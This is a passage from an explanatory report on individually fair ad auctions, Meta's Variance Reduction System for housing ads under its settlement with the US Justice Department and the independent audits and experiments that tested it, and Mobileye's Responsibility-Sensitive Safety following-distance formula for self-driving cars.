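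Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, use a similar pair to show that ad delivery, the platform's choice of who sees an ad, can be unfair even when no advertiser has asked for a biased audience. They looked for this effect in Yahoo's search auction records from 2002 and 2003, using keywords in place of people and comparing those that attracted mostly the same advertisers. Even when each shared advertiser's bids on two keywords were within about 10% of each other, the keywords had different winners at least 30% of the time.

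### A limit on how much outcomes may differ

The rule that Chawla and Jagadeesan want the auction to follow is individual fairness, a definition from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. It requires that the outcomes for two people differ by no more than the people do:

D(A(u₁), A(u₂)) ≤ d(u₁, u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the people, A(u₁) and A(u₂) are their outcomes, D measures the distance between outcomes, and d measures the distance between the people on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ad auction, the outcome is a set of probabilities, one for each ad. If Alice and Bob are 0.1 apart, their chances of seeing any given ad may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The measure d depends on the purpose, since two people can be nearly identical as job candidates but very different as customers for a nursery.

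A platform may not know d, and the law may forbid it to use some of the information that d requires. Chawla and Jagadeesan therefore replace individual fairness with a property of the bids, which the platform can see. They call it value stability, and it requires that small changes in the bids cause only small changes in the probabilities:

|aᵢ(v) − aᵢ(v′)| ≤ f(λ) for every advertiser i

The lists v and v′ contain the bids for the two people, and aᵢ is the probability that advertiser i's ad appears. The number λ is the largest ratio of any advertiser's higher bid to its lower one, which is 1.05 for Alice and Bob. The function f sets how much difference the rule permits, and the paper mostly uses f(λ) = 1 − λ^(−2ℓ), where a smaller ℓ makes the rule stricter. When ℓ is 1, f(1.05) is 1 − 1/1.1025, or about 0.093. The rule then lets Alice's and Bob's chances of seeing A's ad differ by up to 9.3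 percentage points, compared with 100 in the highest-bid auction.

Unlike the 10-metre braking rule, which applied to one drive at a time, value stability compares two auctions, so nobody can find a violation by looking only at what happened to Alice.

### Inverse proportional allocation

An auction can satisfy this property by choosing the winner at random, with better odds for higher bids. The simplest method makes the odds proportional to the bids. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) studied this family of auctions, which satisfy strong fairness guarantees but perform poorly when there are many low bidders. If one advertiser bids $1 and a hundred others bid 10 cents, the $1 ad has only a 9% chance of appearing, and the winning bid averages 18 cents.

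Chawla and Jagadeesan's alternative, inverse proportional allocation, works by subtraction:

1. Give every ad a probability of 1. This is too much, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.
2. Reduce all the probabilities together, but reduce those of low bidders faster. In the simplest version, where ℓ is 1, the speed is 1 divided by the bid, so an ad with half the bid loses probability twice as fast.
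3. If an ad reaches zero, leave it there.
4. Stop when the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose three advertisers bid 10, 5 and 1 cents. The 1-cent ad's probability falls ten times as fast as the 10-cent ad's and soon reaches zero. The other two probabilities fall by a total of 1, with the 10-cent ad losing a third and the 5-cent ad two thirds, so their final chances are 67% and 33%. If a $1 bid competes against a hundred 10-cent bids, the $1 ad appears 90% of the time, and the average winning bid is 91 cents.

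With only two advertisers, the simplest version shows each ad with a probability equal to its share of the total bids. Alice sees A's ad with probability 1.05/2.05, about 51%, and Bob sees it with probability 1.00/2.05, about 49%. Both now have a reasonable chance of seeing B's job ad.

### What the proofs guarantee and what fairness costs

Chawla and Jagadeesan prove that inverse proportional allocation satisfies value stability for any number of advertisers and any bids. They also prove a lower limit on the value that advertisers receive, as a share of what they would receive if the highest bidder always won:

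1 − (1/(ℓ+1)) × (ℓ/(ℓ+1))^ℓ

When ℓ is 1, the guaranteed share is three quarters. The worst case is one advertiser who bids $1 against a great many who bid 50 cents. The $1 ad appears about half the time and a 50-cent ad the other half, for an average of 75 cents. A larger ℓ favours high bids more strongly, which raises the guaranteed value but permits bigger differences between people. The two formulas give these figures for a pair whose bids differ by at most 5%:

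| ℓ | Largest permitted difference in the chance of seeing an ad | Guaranteed share of advertisers' value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 percentage points | 62% |
| 1 | 9.3 percentage points | 75% |
| 2 | 17.7 percentage points | 85% |
| 5 | 38.6 percentage points | 93% |

Chawla and Jagadeesan show that no auction with the same fairness limit can guarantee a share more than 1/k higher than this rule does, unless it relies on advance knowledge of the likely bids. When k advertisers all bid the same amount, at least one of them has a probability of winning of 1/k or less. If that advertiser then bids more and the others bid less, value stability limits how far its probability can rise, even though its ad is now clearly the most valuable.

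On the Yahoo data, the loss was much smaller than the worst case. Inverse proportional allocation kept over 92% of the value when ℓ was 0.1 and over 98% when it was 2.5. In the month the paper describes in detail, 90% of the similar keyword pairs had probabilities within 15 percentage points of each other. However, the bids were nearly twenty years old when the paper appeared. They were also for keywords rather than people, so the test can't show how the auction would treat men and women, for example.

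These figures measure value to advertisers, and the platform's income can fall much further. Under the paper's payment rule, which makes it best for advertisers to bid honestly, the platform can expect about 0.4 cents from the auction for Alice. A highest-bid auction with the same incentive would bring in 1 cent, because the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The loss depends heavily on competition. If ten advertisers each bid 1 cent, the fair auction brings in about 0.94 cents.

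The fairness guarantee also depends on the environment assumption that advertisers bid similar amounts for similar people. For two people who are 0.1 apart, an advertiser's bids may differ by at most 5.4% when ℓ is 1 and 1.1% when ℓ is 5. Raising ℓ to recover value therefore requires enforcing a tighter limit on how much an advertiser's bids differ between similar people.

Real advertisers often don't bid on everyone, because they run out of budget or want only part of the audience. If A bids for Alice but not for Bob, λ is infinite and the rule permits any difference. In the Yahoo test, Chawla and Jagadeesan avoided this problem by comparing only advertisers who had bid on both keywords.

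A more worrying gap is that value stability applies to each ad separately. Suppose 50 employers advertising well-paid jobs each bid 1.03 cents for Bob and 1.00 for Alice, while 50 advertising badly paid jobs each bid 1.00 for Bob and 1.03 for Alice. Inverse proportional allocation with ℓ = 1 shows Bob only well-paid jobs and Alice only badly paid ones. Yet each ad's probability differs by just 2 percentage points between Bob and Alice, well within the limit. Proportional allocation would give Bob a 50.7% chance of seeing a well-paid job and Alice 49.3%.

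Chawla and Jagadeesan acknowledge this weakness. They suggest that a trusted authority could list the sets of ads that need protection, such as all well-paid jobs, and they adapt the auction to treat each set as a unit. But if the authority sorts jobs into three levels of pay and three sectors, and protects each level and each sector, the guaranteed share of value falls from 75% to about 19% when ℓ is 1.

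### Fair bidders, unfair result

The auction for Alice and Bob contained only job ads, but on most platforms employers also compete with shops. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that bidders who are each individually fair can produce an unfair result when they compete, whatever rule the platform uses to choose between them.

An auction can treat similar people differently even when each bidder is fair by the measure that suits its own purpose. Suppose an employer bids for Alice and Bob with the same probability, 80%, because they are equally qualified. A shop that sells household goods bids for Alice 60% of the time and for Bob 10% of the time, because she buys such things and he rarely does. If the shop always outbids the employer, Alice sees the job ad only when the employer bids and the shop doesn't, which gives her a 40% × 80% = 32% chance. Bob's chance is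 90% × 80% = 72%.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing a system's parts separately cannot establish whether the whole system is fair. A system can be fair even when some of its parts look unfair.

Under a proposed remedy called RandomizeThenClassify, the platform first picks an advertiser at random, without regard to who is viewing the page, and only that advertiser may bid. If the employer and the shop each have a 50% chance of being picked, Alice and Bob both see the job ad 40% of the time. But the space stays empty when the chosen advertiser doesn't want the viewer, so Bob sees no ad in 55% of his page views, compared with 18% before.

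Inverse proportional allocation doesn't solve this problem. If the shop bids six times as much for Alice as for Bob, λ is 6, and the permitted difference is 97 percentage points when ℓ is 1. The 2019 paper by Chawla and colleagues shows that requiring individual fairness in every category of ad would greatly reduce the auction's value. Suppose nine people each suit a different category and a tenth suits all nine. Each of the nine may see their ad no more often than the tenth person sees it. The tenth person has only one space to divide among the nine ads, so the other people's chances of seeing their ads add up to at most 1. The auction then achieves at most a fifth of the value it could achieve without the rule, and the tenth person is no better off.

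In the paper, people can therefore name the categories they care about. Each person is guaranteed to see ads from their chosen categories, taken together, at least as often as anyone else does. Within a category, similar people must see a similar mix, so if Alice and Bob both choose jobs, they see ads for well-paid jobs in similar proportions.

This protects people's stated interests together, but not each one separately. Suppose Alice has young children and lists jobs and children's products as her interests. One of the paper's auctions always picks the listed category with the highest bid, so if toy shops outbid employers, she sees no job ads. She could avoid this by listing only jobs, but she would have to know what was happening.

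*Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg, 2022) extends inverse proportional allocation to pages with several ads. The procedure now stops when the probabilities add up to the number of ad spaces, and further steps assign the ads to positions. When ℓ is 1, advertisers still keep at least three quarters of the value, however many spaces there are.

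The auction in their paper also multiplies each bid by the chance of a click, as in the earlier example of the flat and the shoes. Suppose A offers $1 a click and B offers $10, and Alice always clicks A's ad but clicks B's only 1% of the time. Showing her A's ad is worth $1, and showing her B's is worth 10 cents. Bob always clicks both, so for him A's ad is worth $1 and B's is worth $10. Alice and Bob see different ads, but neither has much reason to object. The auction guarantees that if advertisers value two people equally but the two click differently, any difference in what they see favours the ads each is relatively more likely to click.

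The guarantee treats predicted clicks as a person's own preferences, whatever the reason for the prediction. Because Ben's predicted click rate on the flat is low, an auction of this kind could show him fewer flats without breaking its rule.

### Who decides which people are similar

None of these auctions includes a way to measure how similar two people are. Chawla and Jagadeesan consider this an advantage because the platform can leave the measure to the advertisers, whose bids, if fair, reflect it. They imagine an auditor who checks the bids, but if an employer bids 5 cents for Bob and 1 cent for Alice, the auditor can't call this discrimination without deciding how similar the two are as candidates for that job. The 2019 paper lists how to audit and enforce fair bidding as an open problem.

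If employers with well-paid jobs bid twice as much for men, the auction can show those jobs mostly to men and still satisfy value stability. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the bids no longer holds. Microsoft's Grok similarly depended on its purpose labels, which the checker took as given.

The division of labour between advertisers and platform has also become less clear. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that platforms now bid on advertisers' behalf in auctions that the platforms themselves design and control. An auditor asking why a bid was lower for Alice would then have to question the platform, even though the platform was not supposed to need a measure of similarity.

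Measuring the outcomes is difficult too. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that recommend items such as films, and found existing measures of individual fairness incomplete. Some compare how well the recommendations suit each user but ignore whether the users are similar. Others check whether similar users get similar items but ignore whether the items are useful to them. Value stability has the second limitation, since it compares how often people see an ad but not what the ad is worth to them. The paper proposes a measure that accounts for both similarity and usefulness, but someone must still decide which users are similar.

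The auction papers report proofs and a test on old data, but don't describe any platform that uses such an auction. The 2019 paper states that its aim is to understand how fairness and value interact, not to propose a definition for practical use.

Comparing groups avoids the need for a measure of similarity, as Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge, because anyone with the delivery records can count how many men and women saw an ad. But group totals can hide unequal treatment within a group. In one of their examples, shops outbid an employer to show ads to new mothers, and the employer notices that too few women are seeing its job ad. It raises its bids for all women and reaches more women without children. The totals for men and women now match, but new mothers still don't see the job ad because the shops still outbid the employer for them. Despite this weakness, Meta and the US Justice Department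 chose group totals when they agreed limits on the delivery of housing ads.

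## Meta's housing ads and the limits agreed with the US Justice Department

The first complaints about housing ads on Facebook concerned targeting, the advertiser's choice of audience. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that Facebook's algorithms also skewed ad delivery by gender and race. They ran pairs of ads in a way that separated the effect of the algorithms from the effect of targeting. Later studies found skews in job and education ads that may break anti-discrimination law, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) by Imana, Shen and colleagues.

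In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as sex and race. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta had to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the Act then allowed. It also had to stop offering housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics, and to retire a housing-ad tool that found people who "look like" other users. The most demanding term required Meta to build a new system, the Variance Reduction System, to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who actually saw it. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical limits for that gap.

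### The gap between two audiences

An impression is a single showing of an ad to a single person. The agreement compares two shares of impressions for each group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad in that time.
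- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.

The gap between the two, which the agreement calls variance, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but the ad's delivery ratio is 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men, and the ½ avoids counting those impressions twice. (Statisticians use the word "variance" for something else.)

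The eligible ratio is based on past impressions, not the number of people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women fit a landlord's targeting, and the men saw 200 ads each in the last month while the women saw 300. The eligible ratio is 40% for men and 60% for women, and an ad shown equally to both would have a variance of 10%. People who use Facebook less therefore count for less in the baseline. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn based on the research by Imana and colleagues, recommends a target that doesn't depend on earlier ad delivery.

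The sum for race has four terms, one each for African American, Hispanic, white and other users. A limit on the total can allow an ad to exclude a small group. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 8% and never see the ad, while the other groups' shares grow to fill the gap, the variance is only 8%. The calculation also treats sex and race separately. In an audience of equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, all seeing ads equally often, an ad shown only to Black men and white women has a variance of zero for both sex and race. Ebadolahi says the system does not protect against this kind of combined discrimination.

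### How many ads have to comply

The agreement doesn't require every housing ad to stay within a limit. It sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads in a four-month period whose variance is at or below a threshold. The targets for the end of 2023 and afterwards were:

| Variance of at most | Ads with 300 or more impressions | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 90.2% | 91.7% |
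| 5% by sex | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| 10% by estimated race | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 5% by estimated race | 56.8% | 61.0% |

(Imana and colleagues give the last column as 1,000 or more impressions, which makes a difference only to an ad with exactly 1,000.)

Some tolerance is reasonable. If a perfectly neutral system showed an ad 300 times to an evenly divided audience, the split would be off by more than 5 percentage points about 7% of the time by chance alone. With 1,000 impressions this would almost never happen, so the higher targets for ads with more impressions make sense.

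The tolerance for race is much wider than chance would explain, though. Of every 1,000 housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 190 may exceed the 10% limit by race by any amount, so an ad that only white people see can be one of them. Under the 10-metre braking rule a single lapse was a violation, but here only the total over four months can break the agreement. A tenant who never saw the ad for a particular flat therefore can't show that Meta broke it, even with complete records for that ad.

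### How Meta changes who sees an ad

The targets specify a result and leave the method to Meta, which chose to adjust bids. Meta's auction ranks ads by a "total value":

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by another number. In the earlier example, Ben saw the ad for the shoes because the ad for the flat was worth 1.6 cents. If the shoe ad is worth 1.8 cents and we ignore the quality scores, a multiplier of 1.2 raises the flat ad's value to 1.92 cents, and Ben sees that ad instead.

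Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. The ad starts running as usual, until a large enough group of people has seen it.
2. The system measures the group's make-up by sex and estimated race and compares it with the eligible audience.
3. At each new chance to show the ad, the system uses the latest measurements and limited information about the viewer to raise or lower the bid.
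4. It measures the audience again and repeats the process for the rest of the campaign.

Meta trained the program that makes these adjustments by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, before using it in live auctions. The program receives the measured variance and a summary of the viewer as a list of numbers, but not the viewer's sex or race. The summary must still be related to sex and race, because otherwise the program couldn't favour one group over another.

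Meta knows users' sex from what they report, but it doesn't store their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common statistical method that combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their postal area. Meta assigns each person to the most probable group, with a threshold of 50%, so someone with an estimated 55% chance of being Black counts as Black. Imana and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates can be highly inaccurate, and that ignoring the errors can make disparities look smaller than they are.

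Meta also adds random noise to the counts, a technique known as differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from the totals. Imana and colleagues doubt that the estimate needs this protection, since the method is public and anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can repeat it. The drawback is that Meta can point to the noise as a possible explanation for any discrepancy an outside researcher finds.

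### What the reviewer could check

The agreement made Guidehouse, a consulting firm, responsible for verifying compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The department announced that Meta would have to make available any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle any dispute about what that included.

In practice, Guidehouse received a table every four months. For each housing ad it gave the past impressions of the eligible audience and the impressions of the ad, broken down by group, and Meta's own figure for the variance. Guidehouse recalculated every variance and the coverage. In its five reports, up to October 2024, it found that Meta had met all the targets. The results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions include those from the first report, when lower targets applied:

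| Variance of at most | First target | First report | Full target | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5% by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 10% by estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| 5% by estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

The figures improved over time, and the narrow margins on race at the end of 2023 had widened by the following summer. Guidehouse's fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), gives a difference of 0.0% between its coverage figures and Meta's on every measure. Both companies applied the same formula to the same table, so the match is evidence only that Meta's arithmetic was right. Guidehouse had no records of individual users or impressions, so it could do little to check the numbers in the table. Imana and colleagues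 add that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on costs.

Besides checking the arithmetic, Guidehouse created artificial data about imaginary users and ads to test how Meta samples the eligible audience, estimates race and adds noise. The sampling was consistent with random selection. Variance and coverage changed with the probability threshold for assigning race, but Guidehouse accepted 50% as standard practice. It also found that the noise could raise coverage, for example if more ads lay just above a threshold than just below it, but concluded that this hadn't affected the results.

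Guidehouse's questions about the artificial data also led Meta to find a fault in its sampling software. Meta is supposed to estimate each eligible ratio from a sample of about 6,000 users, but the software had been returning samples that were too small. In data from late November and December 2023, about one sample in ten contained less than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse calculated that the possible effect on coverage was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets. Guidehouse had to extrapolate this estimate from five weeks of data to the full four months because Meta had no sampling data for the rest.

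Guidehouse regarded a sample of 385 users as large enough, since it gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points at the usual confidence level. That standard is lenient for this purpose, because an error of 5 points in the eligible ratio for men can change the variance by 5 points, which is all that the stricter limit allows. A sample of 6,000 has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Very few samples contained under 385 users, and Meta draws new ones daily, so some of the errors would cancel out. Still, Meta met one of the race targets by only 1.2 points in this period.

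The review was therefore more useful than a simple recalculation, and the reviewer was open about its methods. But it checked only whether Meta had met the targets, and the agreement gave it no reason to assess how good those targets were.

### Meeting the targets without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues identify three ways for a platform to satisfy the agreement without giving more people access to housing ads.

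Because the formula counts impressions, a platform can lower the variance by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people. Suppose an ad for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex has half the impressions, so if the eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero, even though only one woman saw the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead, meaning the number of different people who see the ad.

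The coverage targets also count all ads above the minimum size equally, although an ad with a million impressions affects far more people than one with a thousand. A platform could therefore meet the targets by controlling the small ads and letting the large ones exceed the limits. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if Meta chose them at random. Under the 61% target for the 5% limit, the ads allowed to exceed the limit could account for up to 90.3% of impressions.

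Nobody has shown that Meta does this. The Justice Department announced that the system would operate on all housing ads. The calculation also assumes that political and housing ads have a similar mix of sizes, which Imana and colleagues consider consistent with Meta's published data. But an outsider couldn't rule it out from the coverage figures. To fix this, they propose setting separate targets for ads of different sizes and having the reviewer check whether the ads that miss the threshold are mostly large ones.

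A platform can also equalise the shares by taking impressions away from the group that has more, which lawyers and philosophers call levelling down. If 600 women and 400 men would each have seen an ad once, and the platform stops showing it to 200 of the women, the delivery ratios become equal but no man is better off. This still complies fully with the agreement, because the agreement sets no minimum for the total number of impressions.

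### Thirty-six pairs of ads

To test the system in practice, Imana and colleagues bought ads and ran each one twice, once declared to Meta as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the declaration. Meta may reject undeclared housing ads, so they used ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair product ad to attract Black women and the golf ad to attract white men, and earlier research had found bias in the delivery of education ads.

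They drew the audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience contained 30,000 people, with 7,500 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta tells advertisers which region their viewers were in but not their race, so for the race experiments the researchers took only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. They could then infer a viewer's race from the region. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged around 1,500 impressions. The researchers tested six ads separately for race and sex, with three different audiences for each test, which made 36 pairs.

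The Variance Reduction System did what the agreement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in all 18, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without the system. This is the best available evidence that the system works, and it comes from independent researchers who are otherwise critical of the system.

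With the system on, an ad also reached 9.82% fewer different people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The cost rose because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches a tenth fewer people, each of them costs about 11% more. The landlord pays this extra cost, and Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the system has changed their bids.

In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on, so the result was more equal but worse for everyone. In another test, the ad's reach fell substantially in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. These results show levelling down in real ads, although six tests of one ad can't show how common it is.

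The researchers couldn't see the eligible ratios that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with the system on. This is partly circular, because it assumes that the system hits its target on average. The estimate was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. The shares were almost the same among the people Meta's software reported matching to real accounts (43% and 57%, and 45% and 55%), which makes the circularity much less worrying.

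Each version of an ad also had its own audience, so that the two wouldn't bid against each other, but this means they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. If Meta treats declared housing ads differently in any other way, the comparison would include that effect too. The campaigns were small, ran in one state and compared two racial groups. Imana and colleagues also corrected an error in their original figures for men's reach and costs, and report that it doesn't affect their conclusions. The fall in variance by race is clear despite these limitations. The 9.82% and 12.02% figures are better read as evidence of a real cost than as an estimate of what a large property company would pay.

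### Job and credit ads

In 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States, as it announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The agreement with the Justice Department sets no targets for these ads.

Imana and colleagues tested the extension by declaring the hair-product ad as a housing, job and credit ad for three audiences. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the impressions went to Black users. That share fell to 43% or 44%, close to the estimated eligible ratio, when they declared it as a housing ad. The share stayed at 55% to 60% for the job and credit declarations, with a variance above 10% every time.

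Meta used what it describes as the same system for job ads, but the effect was much weaker where no court was checking. One ad is a small basis for a general claim, and Meta may have had technical reasons for a weaker setting. But an employer or job-seeker who heard that Meta had extended its fairness system to job ads would reasonably have expected the housing limits to apply there too. Without published targets, there is no standard to hold Meta to, and Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta publish them.

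### Splitting the budget

The extra cost might be unavoidable if ads are to be delivered fairly, as it was in the auctions that Chawla and Jagadeesan studied. To find out, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They divided the $20 into four $5 budgets, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs.

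In the vast majority of the comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. Advertisers can also understand this method immediately, whereas Meta's program makes thousands of small adjustments that they never see.

Imana and colleagues don't present this as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of impressions, because some groups cost more to reach, and the number of separate campaigns grows quickly as one adds age, disability or other characteristics. Ordinary landlords couldn't split the budget themselves, since they rarely know the race of their audience and Meta no longer lets them target housing ads by sex. Meta would have to do it for them, using the race estimates it already uses. The experiment does show that Meta could meet the purpose of the agreement at a lower cost to advertisers than it does now. The agreement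 gives Meta no incentive to look for such a method, because none of its targets cover cost or reach.

### Meta's account

Meta presents the system as an early but significant step in a field without settled standards. The difficulties it lists overlap with some of the criticisms. The system has few chances to learn what works for small ads, and measurements take time to arrive. Reducing the gap for sex, race and (eventually) age at once involves trade-offs, so the system is unlikely to achieve each aim perfectly. Meta also acknowledges that people need to discuss how to choose and measure the baseline, the question that the eligible ratio raises.

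The list omits the cost to advertisers and the difference between impressions and people. Meta also gives no figures for the system's results, and Austin relies on Guidehouse's verification as the evidence of success. That verification is sound evidence that the system reduces variance, which the independent experiments also found. The disagreement is about whether lower variance means that more people hear about a home they could rent. Meta offers no data on that question, and the only available experiments suggest that many ads reach fewer people.

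### After the court's oversight

The court's oversight of the agreement ended on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the Variance Reduction System has kept running since then. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025) dates from January 2025. Copies of Meta's help pages saved by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, show that housing ads still had a special category in September 2026. The category also existed for other reasons, such as restrictions on targeting, so it doesn't show whether the system was still running. An outsider could find out by repeating the paired experiments, which need only an ordinary advertising account. If Meta does still run the system for housing ads, it now does so without court oversight, as it always has for job and credit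 ads.

Two months after the oversight ended, Meta accepted a different set of exact limits. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge in California approved a consent judgment between Meta and 29 state attorneys general, who had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Meta denied the allegations. According to the law firm Hunton, teenagers' accounts will by default be limited to two hours a day on the apps and blocked between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can relax these limits. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to introduce them. Unlike coverage, these limits apply to each account, so a teenager can detect a violation by checking the time. An independent auditor chosen jointly by Meta and the states will also check compliance. But the two hours exclude messaging and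 long-form video, as The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) explains, so a teenager could spend the whole evening on Instagram without using up the allowance. If Meta's competitors accept equivalent terms, the allowance falls to an hour per app, with a maximum of two hours across all of them, and the overnight block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

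## The safe-distance rules proposed by Mobileye

Meta's agreement with the Justice Department allowed some ads to break the limit. Such tolerance is harder to accept on a road, where a single failure can kill someone, so a driving rule has to apply to each car at every moment. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance cameras and software that Intel bought in 2017, proposed one well-known set of such rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The rules define how much space a car must leave, what it must do when it has less, and who is responsible if a crash follows.

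### Blame instead of a promise of no accidents

Test-driving cars and counting the deaths is a slow way to show that they are safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at about one death per million hours, and assume that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours would take about a billion hours of driving, or roughly 30 billion miles. A shorter test could miss a dangerous system by chance. If a car causes one death per 100 million hours, ten times the target rate, a test of that length still has about a 37% chance of recording none. Every change to the planning software would also require repeating the whole test, because other drivers react to what the car does, so old recordings can't show how the new software would perform.

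A company can't promise that its self-driving cars will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can't stop one of them from swerving into it. A rule that forbade such situations would keep the car off the road.

In most crashes, however, one driver is at fault. The law of tort, which deals with harm to others, expects drivers to take "reasonable care", and they do this by assuming that other people may behave badly, but only within limits. RSS states those limits as numbers. Its goal is that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an interpretation of reasonable care that matched human judgement and let the car keep up with traffic, and they also wanted to be able to prove that a car follows it. They started from five common-sense rules:

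1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an independent introduction, describes the approach as breaking safety down into checkable conditions.

### The following distance

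Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), one behind the other, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow for, at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car takes 1 second to respond. In the worst case it is speeding up during that second, at 2 metres per second squared, and afterwards it brakes at only 4. The safe distance is the gap that just prevents a collision, and it has four terms:

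- The reaction distance is how far the rear car travels before it responds, at its original speed: 30 × 1 = 30 metres.
- The acceleration during the reaction time adds ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 metre.
- The rear car's braking distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its braking rate. It is now travelling at 32 metres per second, so this is 32² ÷ (2 × 4) = 128 metres.
- The front car's braking distance is 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56.25 metres. This is subtracted, because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

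The total is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres. In general, where ρ (rho) is the response time and the subscripts r and f stand for the rear and front cars:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. It is enough to compare where the two cars stop, because the gap is never smaller before then. The front car brakes harder, so once their speeds are equal, the gap shrinks until both cars are at rest.

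The two braking rates have different roles. The 8 is an environment assumption, the hardest braking that the rear car has to be ready for. The 4 is a duty, the least braking that the rear car must deliver. Changing either has a large effect:

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe distance at 30 m/s | Time to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 102.75 m | 3.4 s |
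| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60.1 m | 2.0 s |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 38.75 m | 1.3 s |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 159 m | 5.3 s |

A car 80 metres behind another is in danger under the assumptions in the first row but safe under those in the second. An earlier version of the paper assumed that both cars could brake equally hard, as in the third row. The second row happens to match the two-second rule for human drivers, which Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* describes as the everyday counterpart of the formula.

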